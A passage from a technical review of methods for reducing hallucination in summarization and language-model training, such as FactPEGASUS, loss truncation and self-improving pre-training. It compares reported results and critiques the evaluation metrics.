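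This rule does not favor important sentences. A vague statement such as "The fire caused damage" presumably scores well because it is easy to entail. The rule also scores each sentence against all the others, including those that will be removed. If only two sentences report that the fire started in a kitchen, each entails the other, so both score highly. Both may then become targets, leaving nothing in the remaining text to support either. FactPEGASUS avoids this by removing only one sentence, which Wan and Bansal chose to do because they expected longer targets to contain more hallucinations.

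The two projects differ in several other ways:

| | FactPEGASUS | FactGen |
|---|---|---|
| Score | ROUGE-1 plus FactCC | Entailment |
| Target | One sentence | Top 15% of sentences |
| Corpus | C4 | News-like part of C4, about 35 GB |
| Starting point | Architecture of BART-base, apparently trained from scratch | BART-large, already pre-trained |
| Training | 750,000 steps, 256 documents each | 20,000 steps, 2,048 documents each |

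FactPEGASUS therefore saw about 192 million examples and FactGen about 41 million, on top of everything BART had already learned.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

Wan and Bansal isolated the effect of the pre-training objective by training a second model, PEGASUS\*, that differed only in using the original ROUGE rule. They tested both models on XSum in three ways. The first test was zero-shot, with no fine-tuning on summaries. They put a mask symbol at the start of each article, where the BBC's introduction had been, and the model filled the gap as it had in pre-training. The second test used ordinary fine-tuning, and the third used all of FactPEGASUS's additions to fine-tuning, chiefly corrected references. In the table, sentence error is the percentage of summary sentences in which the DAE metric flags an unsupported part, so lower is better.

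| Fine-tuning | Rule for choosing targets | ROUGE-L | FactCC | Sentence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ROUGE | 23.49 | 24.49 | 43.62 |
| None | ROUGE + FactCC | 24.23 | 35.14 | 38.88 |
| Ordinary | ROUGE | 33.17 | 24.14 | 60.01 |
| Ordinary | ROUGE + FactCC | 32.99 | 24.94 | 59.30 |
| With all additions | ROUGE | 31.49 | 32.43 | 39.37 |
| With all additions | ROUGE + FactCC | 31.17 | 34.32 | 38.66 |

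Without fine-tuning, the new rule raises the FactCC score by more than ten points, a 43% increase. But FactCC was also used to choose the training targets, so the model may partly have learned to produce text that scores well on FactCC. DAE was not used in the selection, so it is a better test. It shows a smaller gain that still looks real, with 11% fewer faulty sentences. Part of this gain could come from shorter targets, if PEGASUS\* kept the original practice of removing 30% of sentences.

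After ordinary fine-tuning the advantage almost disappears, shrinking to 0.8 points on FactCC and 0.7 on sentence error. These are single runs, so differences of this size could be chance. The effect at least seems consistent across a set of smaller models. Wan and Bansal tried three versions of ROUGE in the selection rule, with and without FactCC, and fine-tuned each model on XSum. Adding FactCC raised the final FactCC score by 0.7 to 1.5 points and lowered sentence error by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

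Results on two other datasets are no more encouraging. On WikiHow, which consists of how-to articles, sentence error after ordinary fine-tuning was 46.8% with the new rule and 47.3% with the old one. On Gigaword, where the model writes headlines for news items, it was 22.3% with the new rule and 22.7% with the old. BART-base, which was pre-trained to fill in random spans, had lower error than both models, at 45.8% on WikiHow and 19.7% on Gigaword.

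FactGen's results are similar. The table gives Lan and colleagues' XSum results for BART-large after ordinary fine-tuning, with and without the extra pre-training on entailed sentences.

| | ROUGE-L | FactCC | QuestEval | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 36.97 | 22.54 | 45.86 | 37.23 |
| BART with extra pre-training | 37.45 | 23.02 | 46.28 | 37.76 |

All the scores rise by about half a point. Lan and colleagues call the improvement significant on every faithfulness metric, but their table marks only the QuestEval gain as statistically significant.

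Even these small gains may come partly or wholly from extra training on news rather than from the entailment rule. The BART baseline had no extra pre-training, while the other model had 20,000 more steps on news. Zhang and colleagues had already found that pre-training on news instead of general web pages improves ROUGE scores on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. A second BART, trained for just as long on randomly chosen sentences, would have separated the two explanations. In the same tests, a released version of PEGASUS with no support check scored higher than the extra-trained BART on all three faithfulness metrics (24.40, 47.82 and 38.10), although it is a larger model and was trained on far more text.

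The extra pre-training had a more mixed effect when Lan and colleagues combined it with their main fine-tuning method, a ranking loss based on FactCC. It lowered FactCC from 40.96 to 37.42 but raised QuestEval from 44.39 to 45.63, SummaC from 39.19 to 40.25 and ROUGE-L from 34.94 to 36.86. Pre-training may have kept the model from fitting FactCC too closely at the expense of the other metrics. If so, it stabilizes fine-tuning more than it directly improves faithfulness.

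### How fine-tuning undoes the gain

A few-shot experiment by Wan and Bansal suggests why so little of the effect of pre-training survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their models on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 XSum examples. With ordinary references, both the PEGASUS\* model and the one pre-trained on supported sentences began to lose faithfulness after only ten examples. With corrected references and an added loss that penalizes constructed errors, however, sentence error fell from 38.9% with no examples to 33.0% with 1,000, while FactCC stayed close to where it began (35.1 and 34.4). Fine-tuning therefore does not in itself destroy the earlier training, and what the model learns from the examples matters more.

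Even ten examples can matter, because most XSum references contain something unsupported and the model sees each example many times in training that could run for up to 2,000 steps. The automatic entailment filter in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) gives a lower estimate of how many references have unsupported content, rejecting 40% of the XSum training set.

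Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, followed the process over full-length fine-tuning. They saved BART-large and PEGASUS at ten points during training, generated summaries for 800 articles at each point, and used a classifier to count sentences with errors. On XSum, errors became more common as training continued, although the researchers had expected them to become rarer. BART's summaries were already about as abstractive as the references after 10% of the training, so the later errors did not come from copying less. ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 to 44.7 over the same period, so a developer who selects the checkpoint with the best ROUGE score will tend to select a less faithful one.

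The probabilities of single words suggest the same order of learning. In one example, an article describes a suspect package at a politician's office in Belfast. The reference mentions the package but also contains the word "Party", which the article does not support. BART gave "package" a high probability early in training, while the probability of "Party" rose only later. Goyal and colleagues found that unsupported words in references generally had lower probabilities than supported ones throughout training.

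They also tested directly whether a behavior learned in one stage of training lasts into the next. They took a BART model that had already learned XSum's highly abstractive style and fine-tuned it on CNN/DailyMail, whose references copy more. After a small number of steps, it copied about as much as a model that had never been trained on XSum. This experiment measured abstraction rather than faithfulness, but there is no obvious reason why faithfulness would last longer when the new references are unfaithful.

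At least some of the deterioration on XSum has a cause other than losing what the special pre-training taught. During ordinary fine-tuning, sentence error rose by 20 points for the model with supported targets and by 16 points for PEGASUS\*, which had no such pre-training. Goyal and colleagues found that models copy heavily from the article at the start of fine-tuning, and copied text is usually faithful. Much of both models' zero-shot faithfulness may therefore come from copying.

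Pre-training on supported sentences still helps somewhat when the references are clean. With all of FactPEGASUS's additions to fine-tuning, it improves FactCC by 1.9 points and sentence error by 0.7 points (last two rows of the XSum table above). But those additions alone had already raised PEGASUS\* from 24.14 to 32.43 on FactCC, about four fifths of the total improvement.

### Supported targets for tables and dialogue

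Tables allow a stricter guarantee because a program can check a statement against a table exactly. In *PLoG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) pre-trained models to read a table and write a logical form, which is a statement in a small formal language. For example, a logical form might be the statement that five rows have a date after August 5, 1972. To make each training example, they filled one of 35 templates with columns and values from the table and ran it from the innermost operation outward. In the date example, the program filters the rows, counts them and puts the count into the statement. Because the results are computed this way, every target is true of its table. This produced about 427,000 training examples for the LogicNLG dataset and 800,000 for ContLog. They then fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way to write sentences instead of logical forms.

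This time, human evaluation confirmed the gain. Three annotators judged 200 sentences from each model on each dataset, and the table gives the percentage that at least two of them rated fully correct.

| Model | LogicNLG, ordinary | LogicNLG, with logical forms | ContLog, ordinary | ContLog, with logical forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 40.5 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| T5-large | 55.0 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 79.0 |
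| BART-large | 49.5 | 67.5 | 56.5 | 74.5 |

The effects of this pre-training lasted when those of FactPEGASUS's did not, probably in part because of the fine-tuning data. Every ContLog reference comes from a dataset in which annotators had written a matching logical form, so the references mostly describe what the table contains, and fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to add things the table doesn't contain. The tasks also require different skills. BART and T5 were bad at counting and comparing rows, while a summarizer mostly needs to avoid adding details.

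The guarantee itself may matter less than it seems, though. BART-large gained most on both datasets, yet only 50% to 62% of the logical forms it wrote were correct, mainly because it misspelled function names and mismatched brackets. T5-large got more than 92% right and gained less. Some of the benefit may come from practice in reading tables, which the ordinary models did not have. The one failure was T5-base on LogicNLG, where annotators saw no improvement even though an automatic checker reported a rise in accuracy from 52.4% to 61.7%.

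An earlier project, *KGPT* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2020), reversed the procedure by looking for data to match existing sentences. It paired each Wikipedia sentence with facts from the database WikiData about the entities the sentence links to, then kept the 7 million sentences, out of 12 million, whose words overlapped most with the facts. Like ROUGE, this filter measures word overlap, so it can accept sentences that the facts don't support. For example, "An Italian player plays for A.S. Roma" passes when the facts say only that the club is in Italy. In a human check of 100 outputs, the pre-trained model still hallucinated less than the same model without pre-training.

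In Chen and colleagues' experiments, pre-training helped much more when the model had little data for fine-tuning. On WebNLG, a dataset of facts and matching descriptions, it raised BLEU from 5.9 to 41.2 when the model was fine-tuned on 5% of the training data, but only from 62.3 to 63.8 when it was fine-tuned on all of it. BLEU counts word sequences shared with the reference, so it does not test faithfulness directly.

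For dialogue, *GODEL* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2022) added a stage of pre-training on conversations that come with a document or database. Such data are expensive to collect, so *KPT* (Zhu, Mi and colleagues, 2022) creates the supporting text from the conversation alone. A language model estimates how predictable each word in the conversation is, and the 30% least predictable words, leaving out common ones such as "the", become keywords. The model being trained then has to write a reply given the conversation so far and the reply's keywords, so it does not have to guess those hard-to-predict words.

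Real background texts contain much that a reply should ignore, so in half of the examples the input also includes keywords from one to five other turns of the conversation. A fifth of these examples leave out the reply's own keywords, to teach the model that it need not use what it receives. But in these examples, a tenth of the total, the model must again produce unpredictable words that the input does not supply. Zhu and colleagues pre-trained on 2.5 million dialogues and report better results than GODEL on four tasks with little fine-tuning data. For persona and Wikipedia dialogues, however, they measured grounding by word overlap with the background text, which rewards using that text but does little to penalize additions.

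Other work on dialogue has selected turns by importance alone. *DIONYSUS* (2022), a model for summarizing conversations, selects the turns that overlap most with a summary written by another model, without checking whether the remaining turns support the selected ones.

One newer result fits poorly with the idea that pre-trained models hallucinate because their training targets are unsupported. Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, trained a decoder-only model with 1.1 billion parameters to predict each next token, but masked a random 15% of the input tokens. The model therefore had less support for each prediction than it would in ordinary training. After the same instruction tuning, it still produced more summaries that language-model judges considered free of hallucinations than the model trained without masking. The rate was higher by 2 to 9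 percentage points in all nine combinations of three judges and three datasets. Zhuang and colleagues think that masking teaches the model to concentrate its attention on fewer, more relevant tokens. The evidence is weak, because each rate is based on only 100 summaries, and the judges compared the outputs with reference summaries, which on XSum are often unfaithful themselves. Even the masked model's rate on XSum was only 13% to 19%.

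## Factuality signals in the pre-training of general language models

In pre-training, general language models learn to continue any text using only the preceding part, called the prefix. The prefix rarely determines what should follow. If a web page begins with a chemist's name, a continuation that gives her date of birth can be true or false, but it can't be faithful because nothing in the prefix supports the date. Training objectives for these models therefore aim mainly at factuality, and the model must draw the facts from what it has already learned.

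Cleaning the training text would not be enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that ordinary pre-training should produce errors even if the text contained none. Their argument compares writing a true statement with recognizing one. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and say that the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. Then

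$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's own outputs that are wrong, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ the share of test statements it misjudges, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training distribution. Pre-training tends to make this gap small.

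Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model misjudges 10% of the test statements and its calibration error $\delta$ is 0.01, at least 2(0.1) − 1/364 − 0.01, or about 19%, of the birthdays it writes are wrong. Rare birthdays are hard to learn because no pattern connects a name with a date. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

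The bound constrains only models that closely match the distribution of their training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches that text poorly. In principle, an objective that rewards something besides likelihood can therefore reduce errors.

### Topic prefixes and a loss on the end of the sentence

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) first trained a model further on Wikipedia, but this hardly improved its factual accuracy. Many of the remaining errors came from confusing names that occur in similar contexts. For example, their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, attributed the novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books.

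They made two changes to the training. One was to put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of each sentence. Articles often call their subject "he" or "it", and training cuts long articles into pieces, so a model may see a sentence without the name it refers to. The other change was to the loss. The start of a sentence is rarely false, because little has been claimed yet, so they counted only the second half. For a sentence of $n$ tokens,

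$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \geq n/2} \log p(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the title and any earlier text. One of their examples is the sentence "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois from 2005 to 2008". The title makes clear that "he" is Barack Obama, and with one token per word the loss starts at "senator". More elaborate ways of choosing the starting point worked no better than halving the sentence.

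Lee and colleagues tested the models by having them continue true and false statements and comparing the results with Wikipedia. Name error is the percentage of names in the output that do not appear in the relevant article. The entailment rate is the percentage of outputs that an entailment model classifies as following from a sentence in that article. Diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of one prompt. The table gives results for true prompts, with each token sampled from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

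| Model | Name error | Entailment rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 52.4 | 2.9 | 0.88 |
| … with more training on Wikipedia | 52.5 | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| … with titles added | 34.4 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| … with titles and the half-sentence loss | 31.6 | 7.6 | 0.81 |
| 530 billion parameters | 33.3 | 11.8 | 0.90 |
| … with titles and the half-sentence loss | 18.3 | 19.3 | 0.68 |

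At 1.3 billion parameters, the titles account for most of the fall in name error, while the new loss improves entailment more. Lee and colleagues' main result is a larger fall, from 33.3% to 14.5% for the biggest model, but it also includes a new sampling method that becomes less random toward the end of each sentence. That combination cut diversity to 0.33. Always choosing the most probable token lowered the original 530-billion-parameter model's name error to 20.9% and gave an entailment rate of 31.9%, higher than any of the specially trained models achieved, but the text was very repetitive.

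The name-error measure is also closer to faithfulness than to factuality, because it checks names against a single source, a Wikipedia article that the model cannot see. A true statement counts as an error if it includes a name that the article lacks. Training on Wikipedia sentences labeled with their article titles presumably teaches a model which names belong in which article, which would lower name error more than it improves general accuracy. On 200 continuations, name error correlated at −0.77 with one researcher's judgments, but at only −0.46 with the majority view when two crowd workers' judgments were included.

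Later work has used similar prefixes mainly to make pre-training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web domain before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the rest, so that the finished model works without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, while broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained topic labels also speed up training. This fits Lee and colleagues' result, since an article title is about as fine-grained as a label can be. However, these gains are on general language tasks and do not show that the models state fewer falsehoods. The gains may also depend on the task, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*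 (2025) found an improvement for tasks with long prompts but none for those with short ones.

### Rewarding whole continuations

Lee and colleagues still trained their models to predict the next token of human text. A more radical approach, from Meta, lets the model write its own continuations and rewards the factual ones. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, call it self-improving pre-training. For factuality it works as follows:

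1. Cut a training document into a prefix and the 128 tokens that follow it, called the suffix.
2. Sample 16 continuations of the prefix from the model, each up to 128 tokens long.
3. Give the prefix, the original suffix and each continuation to a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which acts as the judge. A continuation scores 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one.
4. Have the judge compare the continuations in pairs for quality, chiefly coherence. The share of comparisons that a continuation wins is its quality score, which is added to the factuality score.
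5. Take the continuations with the highest and lowest totals and apply online DPO, which raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. "Online" means that the pairs come from the model as it currently stands.

A continuation with a possible hallucination can outscore one with no hallucination if its quality is high enough. For example, a continuation with no hallucination that wins 6 of its 15 comparisons scores 1 + 0.40 = 1.40. One with a possible hallucination that wins 14 of 15 scores 0.5 + 0.93 = 1.43, so training would reinforce it instead.

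Tan and colleagues took a pre-trained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters and trained it for 2,000 more steps on SlimPajama, a filtered collection of web pages, books and other text. The table compares the resulting model with the starting model and with a model that had ordinary next-token training on the same collection.

| Test | Starting model | Ordinary continued pre-training | Self-improving pre-training |
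|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama continuations | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval question answering | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval summarization | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, first scoring method | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, second scoring method | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

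The new method did best on every test. Tan and colleagues report a 36.2% relative improvement over standard pre-training, but they calculate this from the starting model's score of 42.3. The improvement over the model given ordinary continued training is 31%.

The scores also mean different things. On FActScore and HaluEval they are win rates. The judge compares one output from the tested model with one from the starting model and decides which is more faithful to a supplied text, so the starting model scores about 50. A score of 84.7 on summarization means that the tested model's summaries beat those of the starting model, a small model with no instruction tuning, 84.7% of the time, not that 84.7% of them were faithful. Even ordinary continued training won 61.5% of the time.

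### How far to trust the gain

GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards in training and then judged every test except TruthfulQA. On SlimPajama, it used the same prompt for both. A model trained this way can learn the judge's blind spots as well as its knowledge. Similarly, selecting summaries by FactCC raised their FactCC scores but not their QuestEval scores. The best evidence against this worry comes from TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. The gains over ordinary training there were 6 to 7 points, which is worthwhile but much smaller than most of the gains measured by the judge.

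A run that rewarded quality alone also supports the method. Its text had a slightly higher win rate with the judge than the factuality run's (86.3% against 84.0%), but its factuality average was 43.6, no better than ordinary training. So the judge was not just rating well-written text as accurate, and the factuality reward had an effect that the quality reward did not.

What it did is less clear. The judge is told to accept a statement if the prefix, the original suffix or general world knowledge supports it. BART's sentence about Gerrard could pass as world knowledge, although its source never mentioned him. The instructions also allow off-topic and invented material if it is plausible. A model could therefore score well by writing vaguely. The FActScore and HaluEval tests might not reveal this, because their judge is told not to penalize generic answers or missing details. Counting the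 correct facts in each output would help show whether this happened.

Measured hallucination rates also vary widely with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Tan and colleagues gave three judges the same instructions and the same 200 test cases. GPT-OSS-120B flagged definite hallucinations in 55% of the model's continuations, GPT-4o in 63% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 25%. GPT-OSS-120B's figure ranged from 43% to 93% depending on how the instructions were worded. Without the original suffix for comparison, it flagged definite hallucinations in 21% of the human-written suffixes themselves, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. The original suffix therefore seems to matter a great deal, and in a sense it serves as the missing source.

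Tan and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and its results cast doubt on the HaluEval scores in particular. It had a win rate of 70.5% on FActScore but only 14.9% on HaluEval summarization and 8.3% on HaluEval question answering. A much larger and newer model is unlikely to be so much less faithful than the 1.4-billion-parameter one. More likely, its answers differed in length or format in a way that lowered the judge's scores, and a change in length or format could also explain part of the rise to 84.7.

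The factuality results provide little evidence about training a model this way from scratch. Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch only for safety, in runs of 21,000 steps that sampled one continuation per prefix and trained on whichever text the judge preferred. The safety score rose from 85.2 to 97.5, but training on safe rewrites of the suffixes, with no judge, reached 96.7. The factuality runs used no rewrites. Early in training a model's own continuations are mostly poor, so a factuality run from scratch would at first have few good ones to reward.

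The tests also don't show whether the gain would persist after later fine-tuning, because they measured the model directly after this stage. FactPEGASUS looked best at this point too, before fine-tuning on XSum erased most of its advantage.

### What it costs

Next-token training learns from every token of a 2,048-token passage in a single pass. In this method, the model generates 16 continuations of 128 tokens each, also 2,048 tokens in total, one token at a time, and then learns from only two of them, or 256 tokens. Judging the continuations adds much more computation, because each prefix needs 16 factuality judgments and 120 pairwise comparisons from a model with over 80 times as many parameters as the one being trained. With 256 prefixes per step, 2,000 steps require about 70 million judgments and comparisons.

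Tan and colleagues accept that the method is slower. They argue that computing power will keep growing while the supply of new text runs out, so that extra computation per document will become a good trade. Their own results suggest some savings in the meantime:

| Continuations per prefix | Judgments per prefix | Average factuality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 48.8 |
| 8 | 36 | 56.9 |
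| 16 | 136 | 57.6 |

Going from 8 continuations to 16 nearly quadruples the amount of judging and adds 0.7 points. Another shortcut was to compare each of the 8 continuations with a single text instead of with all the others. Factuality fell only to 55.7, but the win rate for quality dropped from 83.1% to 64.2%.

### Other ways to move factuality earlier

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) also use DPO during continued pre-training, but to teach specific facts. They argue that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. If a model reads a thousand times that one brand's shoes are red and once that another's are blue, it may learn to say "red" whatever the brand. Their method finds the wrong answers a model favors for each type of question and uses them as the rejected outputs, with the correct answer as the preferred one. The loss is the DPO loss plus a weighted next-token loss on the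 correct statement. The table gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| DPO loss only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 13.4 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

DPO alone made the results worse. When the correct answer starts with a very low probability, DPO can widen the gap between the correct and wrong answers by pushing the wrong one down further without raising the correct one. The next-token loss compensates for this. But Liu and colleagues appear to have trained on the same PopQA questions that they tested, repeated three times. If so, the figures measure how well a model can memorize a list of answers, and don't measure its accuracy on facts outside the list. The training also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BBH, a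 set of reasoning tasks, from 71.8 to 66.1.

Other work on reinforcement learning before post-training has aimed to improve reasoning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helps a model after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, although the corpus was rich in reasoning. Tan and colleagues use a mid-training stage between pre-training and post-training. In this stage, a model writes out thoughts before continuing a text and earns a reward if the continuation matches the original closely enough. Both suggest that rewards can work this early, but a mathematical answer is much easier to check than a paragraph of general prose.

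Checking outputs against documents would make the factuality reward more reliable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does this in post-training, giving a reward of 1 only if nothing in the output contradicts retrieved documents, and reports that the hallucination rate for long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. In principle, the same check could replace the judge's world knowledge in pre-training, but it would require a search for every continuation.

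Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, add an external source of facts to pre-training. They used a language model to mark specific facts in Wikipedia text, such as birth dates, and stored them in a database of 54.6 million entries. At each marked fact, the training text contains a database query followed by the answer. The loss excludes the answer, so the model learns to look up the fact and use it, with little pressure to memorize it. During generation, the model writes a query, receives the stored value and continues the text.

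This model, which has 382 million parameters, scored 31.9 on the original FActScore, which measures the percentage of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports. The same model trained without the database scored 14.0, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0. The test suits the method because the database also comes from Wikipedia. When the task was to complete short factual statements, the share of correct first tokens barely changed, from 34.5% to 34.6%. The approach also covers only facts that fit a form such as "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769", which excludes most of what must be correct in a summary or a long answer.

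## Fine-tuning with corrected references and constructed errors

Ordinary fine-tuning on XSum's noisy references erased most of FactPEGASUS's gains from pre-training. Researchers have tried two remedies during fine-tuning. One drops, masks or corrects unsupported claims in the references so that the model doesn't learn them. The other shows the model faulty summaries and trains it to avoid them.

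### Dropping references with a high loss

Unsupported claims have a large influence on maximum likelihood training because a token's loss rises without limit as its probability falls, reaching 6.9 at a probability of 0.001. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed ignoring the references with the highest loss. They read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source. One headline placed a Microsoft release on a Thursday, although the source gave no day. The headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

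Loss truncation works as follows:

1. Train on all the references for a while, because early losses don't yet separate good references from bad ones.
2. From the losses of the last 10,000 examples, find the cutoff above which a chosen fraction $c$ of them lies. Update it every 10,000 examples.
3. Set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff.

The method needs no labels and no faithfulness metric, and it comes with a guarantee. Let $\hat{p}$ be the model's distribution over outputs, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the distribution of references, and $p_t$ the distribution of the references that remain after dropping a fraction $c$. Then

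$$|\hat{p} - p_{\mathrm{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat{p}) + 2c + c^2$$

The left side is the square of the total variation distance, which is 0 if no classifier could tell the model's outputs from references and 1 if a classifier always could. The KL term shrinks as the model fits the remaining references better. But on Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6, which makes the last two terms 1.56. Since the left side can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at that setting. Dropping 60% of headlines when only 35% are bad also removes many good ones.

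Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The truncated model scored 3.79, the references 3.63, and the ordinary model with beam search 3.51. However, the truncated model's headlines came from sampling many candidates and choosing among the most probable tenth. The workers did not rate that model without this selection, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from truncation.

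*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) tested the method on five datasets. Cochrane and MedEasi contain simplified medical texts, and ASSET contains simplified non-medical texts. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a name, date, number or medical condition that does not appear in the source. This test is strict because it probably also counts some harmless rewordings.

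| Dataset | Ordinary | Loss truncation | Truncation by entity loss | Unsupported sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

Truncation helped everywhere, but only slightly on XSum. After one pass through the XSum data, references with unsupported entities had an average loss of 0.049 and references without them 0.043, so no cutoff could separate the two groups. Flores and Cohan therefore based the cutoff on the loss of entity tokens alone. This made matters worse on XSum, because unsupported entities there had a lower loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35). Their starting model had already been fine-tuned on XSum, so it may have learned the unsupported entities before truncation began. On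 Cochrane, the improvement was large, but ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 21.8 and QuestEval from 0.523 to 0.446, which suggests the model avoided unsupported entities partly by writing worse summaries.

### Masking the unsupported words

Dropping a whole reference for one unsupported name wastes the rest of it. Goyal and colleagues therefore truncate single tokens, ignoring those with a high loss after an initial period of ordinary training. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, instead choose the tokens with the DAE metric, so the decision rests on the source and not on how hard a token is to predict. The loss becomes

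$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} M_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $M_t$ is 0 if DAE considers the word unsupported and 1 otherwise.

For example, an XSum article used by Wan and Bansal reports that a footballer named Arteta has retired from playing and wept after his last match for Arsenal. The reference is "Former Arsenal midfielder Mikel Arteta has taken up a coaching role at Manchester City", but neither "Mikel" nor "Manchester City" appears in the article. If DAE flags exactly those three words, masking removes only them from the loss. The model still trains on "at", so it learns to begin a phrase that it can complete only by naming a place or club. Masking also doesn't show the model what to write instead of the masked words.

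Goyal and Durrett trained this version of DAE on 2,000 human-annotated XSum summaries. It found 83.9% of the hallucinated words in a test set, but 38% of the words it flagged were not hallucinated. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose this version by its test results. They then fine-tuned BART on 50,000 examples with each method and had seven people judge summaries of 50 articles. The average share of "factual" verdicts was 46.5% with masking, 39.1% with loss truncation and 37.4% with ordinary training.

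### Letting the model reject a token

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, let the model learn how far to ignore each token. They add a rejection symbol to the vocabulary. If $r_t$ is the probability of that symbol at position $t$, and $q_t$ is the reference token's share of the remaining probability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[ -(1-r_t)\log q_t \;-\; \alpha \log(1-r_t) \right]$$

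A higher $r_t$ reduces the first term, the ordinary loss on the token, but increases the second, the penalty for rejecting it. With $\alpha = 1$, the paper's usual setting, rejection lowers the total loss only when $q_t$ is below $1/e$, or about 0.37.

In one XSum example, the reference says that a planned cancer research centre in Manchester received £12.8m from the government, but the article gives no amount. Suppose that without rejection the model gives "12.8" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61. Setting $r_t$ to 0.78 minimizes the total loss at 2.53 and reduces the training signal for the number to 22% of what it was.

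The model never writes the symbol. During beam search, its probabilities serve as a penalty on outputs in which the model would have liked to reject something:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{\lambda}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{1}{1-r_t}$$

For the Manchester article, all six of ordinary BART's candidates included a sum of money, from £1.2m to £5m. With the penalty, the new model wrote that details of the centre had been revealed and did not mention a sum.

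The table gives XSum results. The FactCC and DAE scores are the percentages of summaries each metric accepts. For truncation, the table shows the strongest of three settings, which drops 70% of the data.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | FactCC | DAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 22.8 | 34.6 |
| Truncation of whole references | 42.7 | 25.5 | 38.8 |
| Truncation of tokens | 35.5 | 27.2 | 41.7 |
| Rejection loss | 45.1 | 26.1 | 39.1 |
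| Rejection loss with penalty (λ = 5) | 41.4 | 32.3 | 43.4 |

The rejection loss alone matched or beat whole-reference truncation without lowering ROUGE. In 150 comparisons using a milder penalty, people judged its summary more faithful than ordinary BART's 39.3% of the time and less faithful 23.3% of the time. The margin over token truncation was only 32.0% to 26.0%, or nine summaries. The gain also depends on having alternatives to choose from, because the error rate with greedy search was almost the same as BART's.

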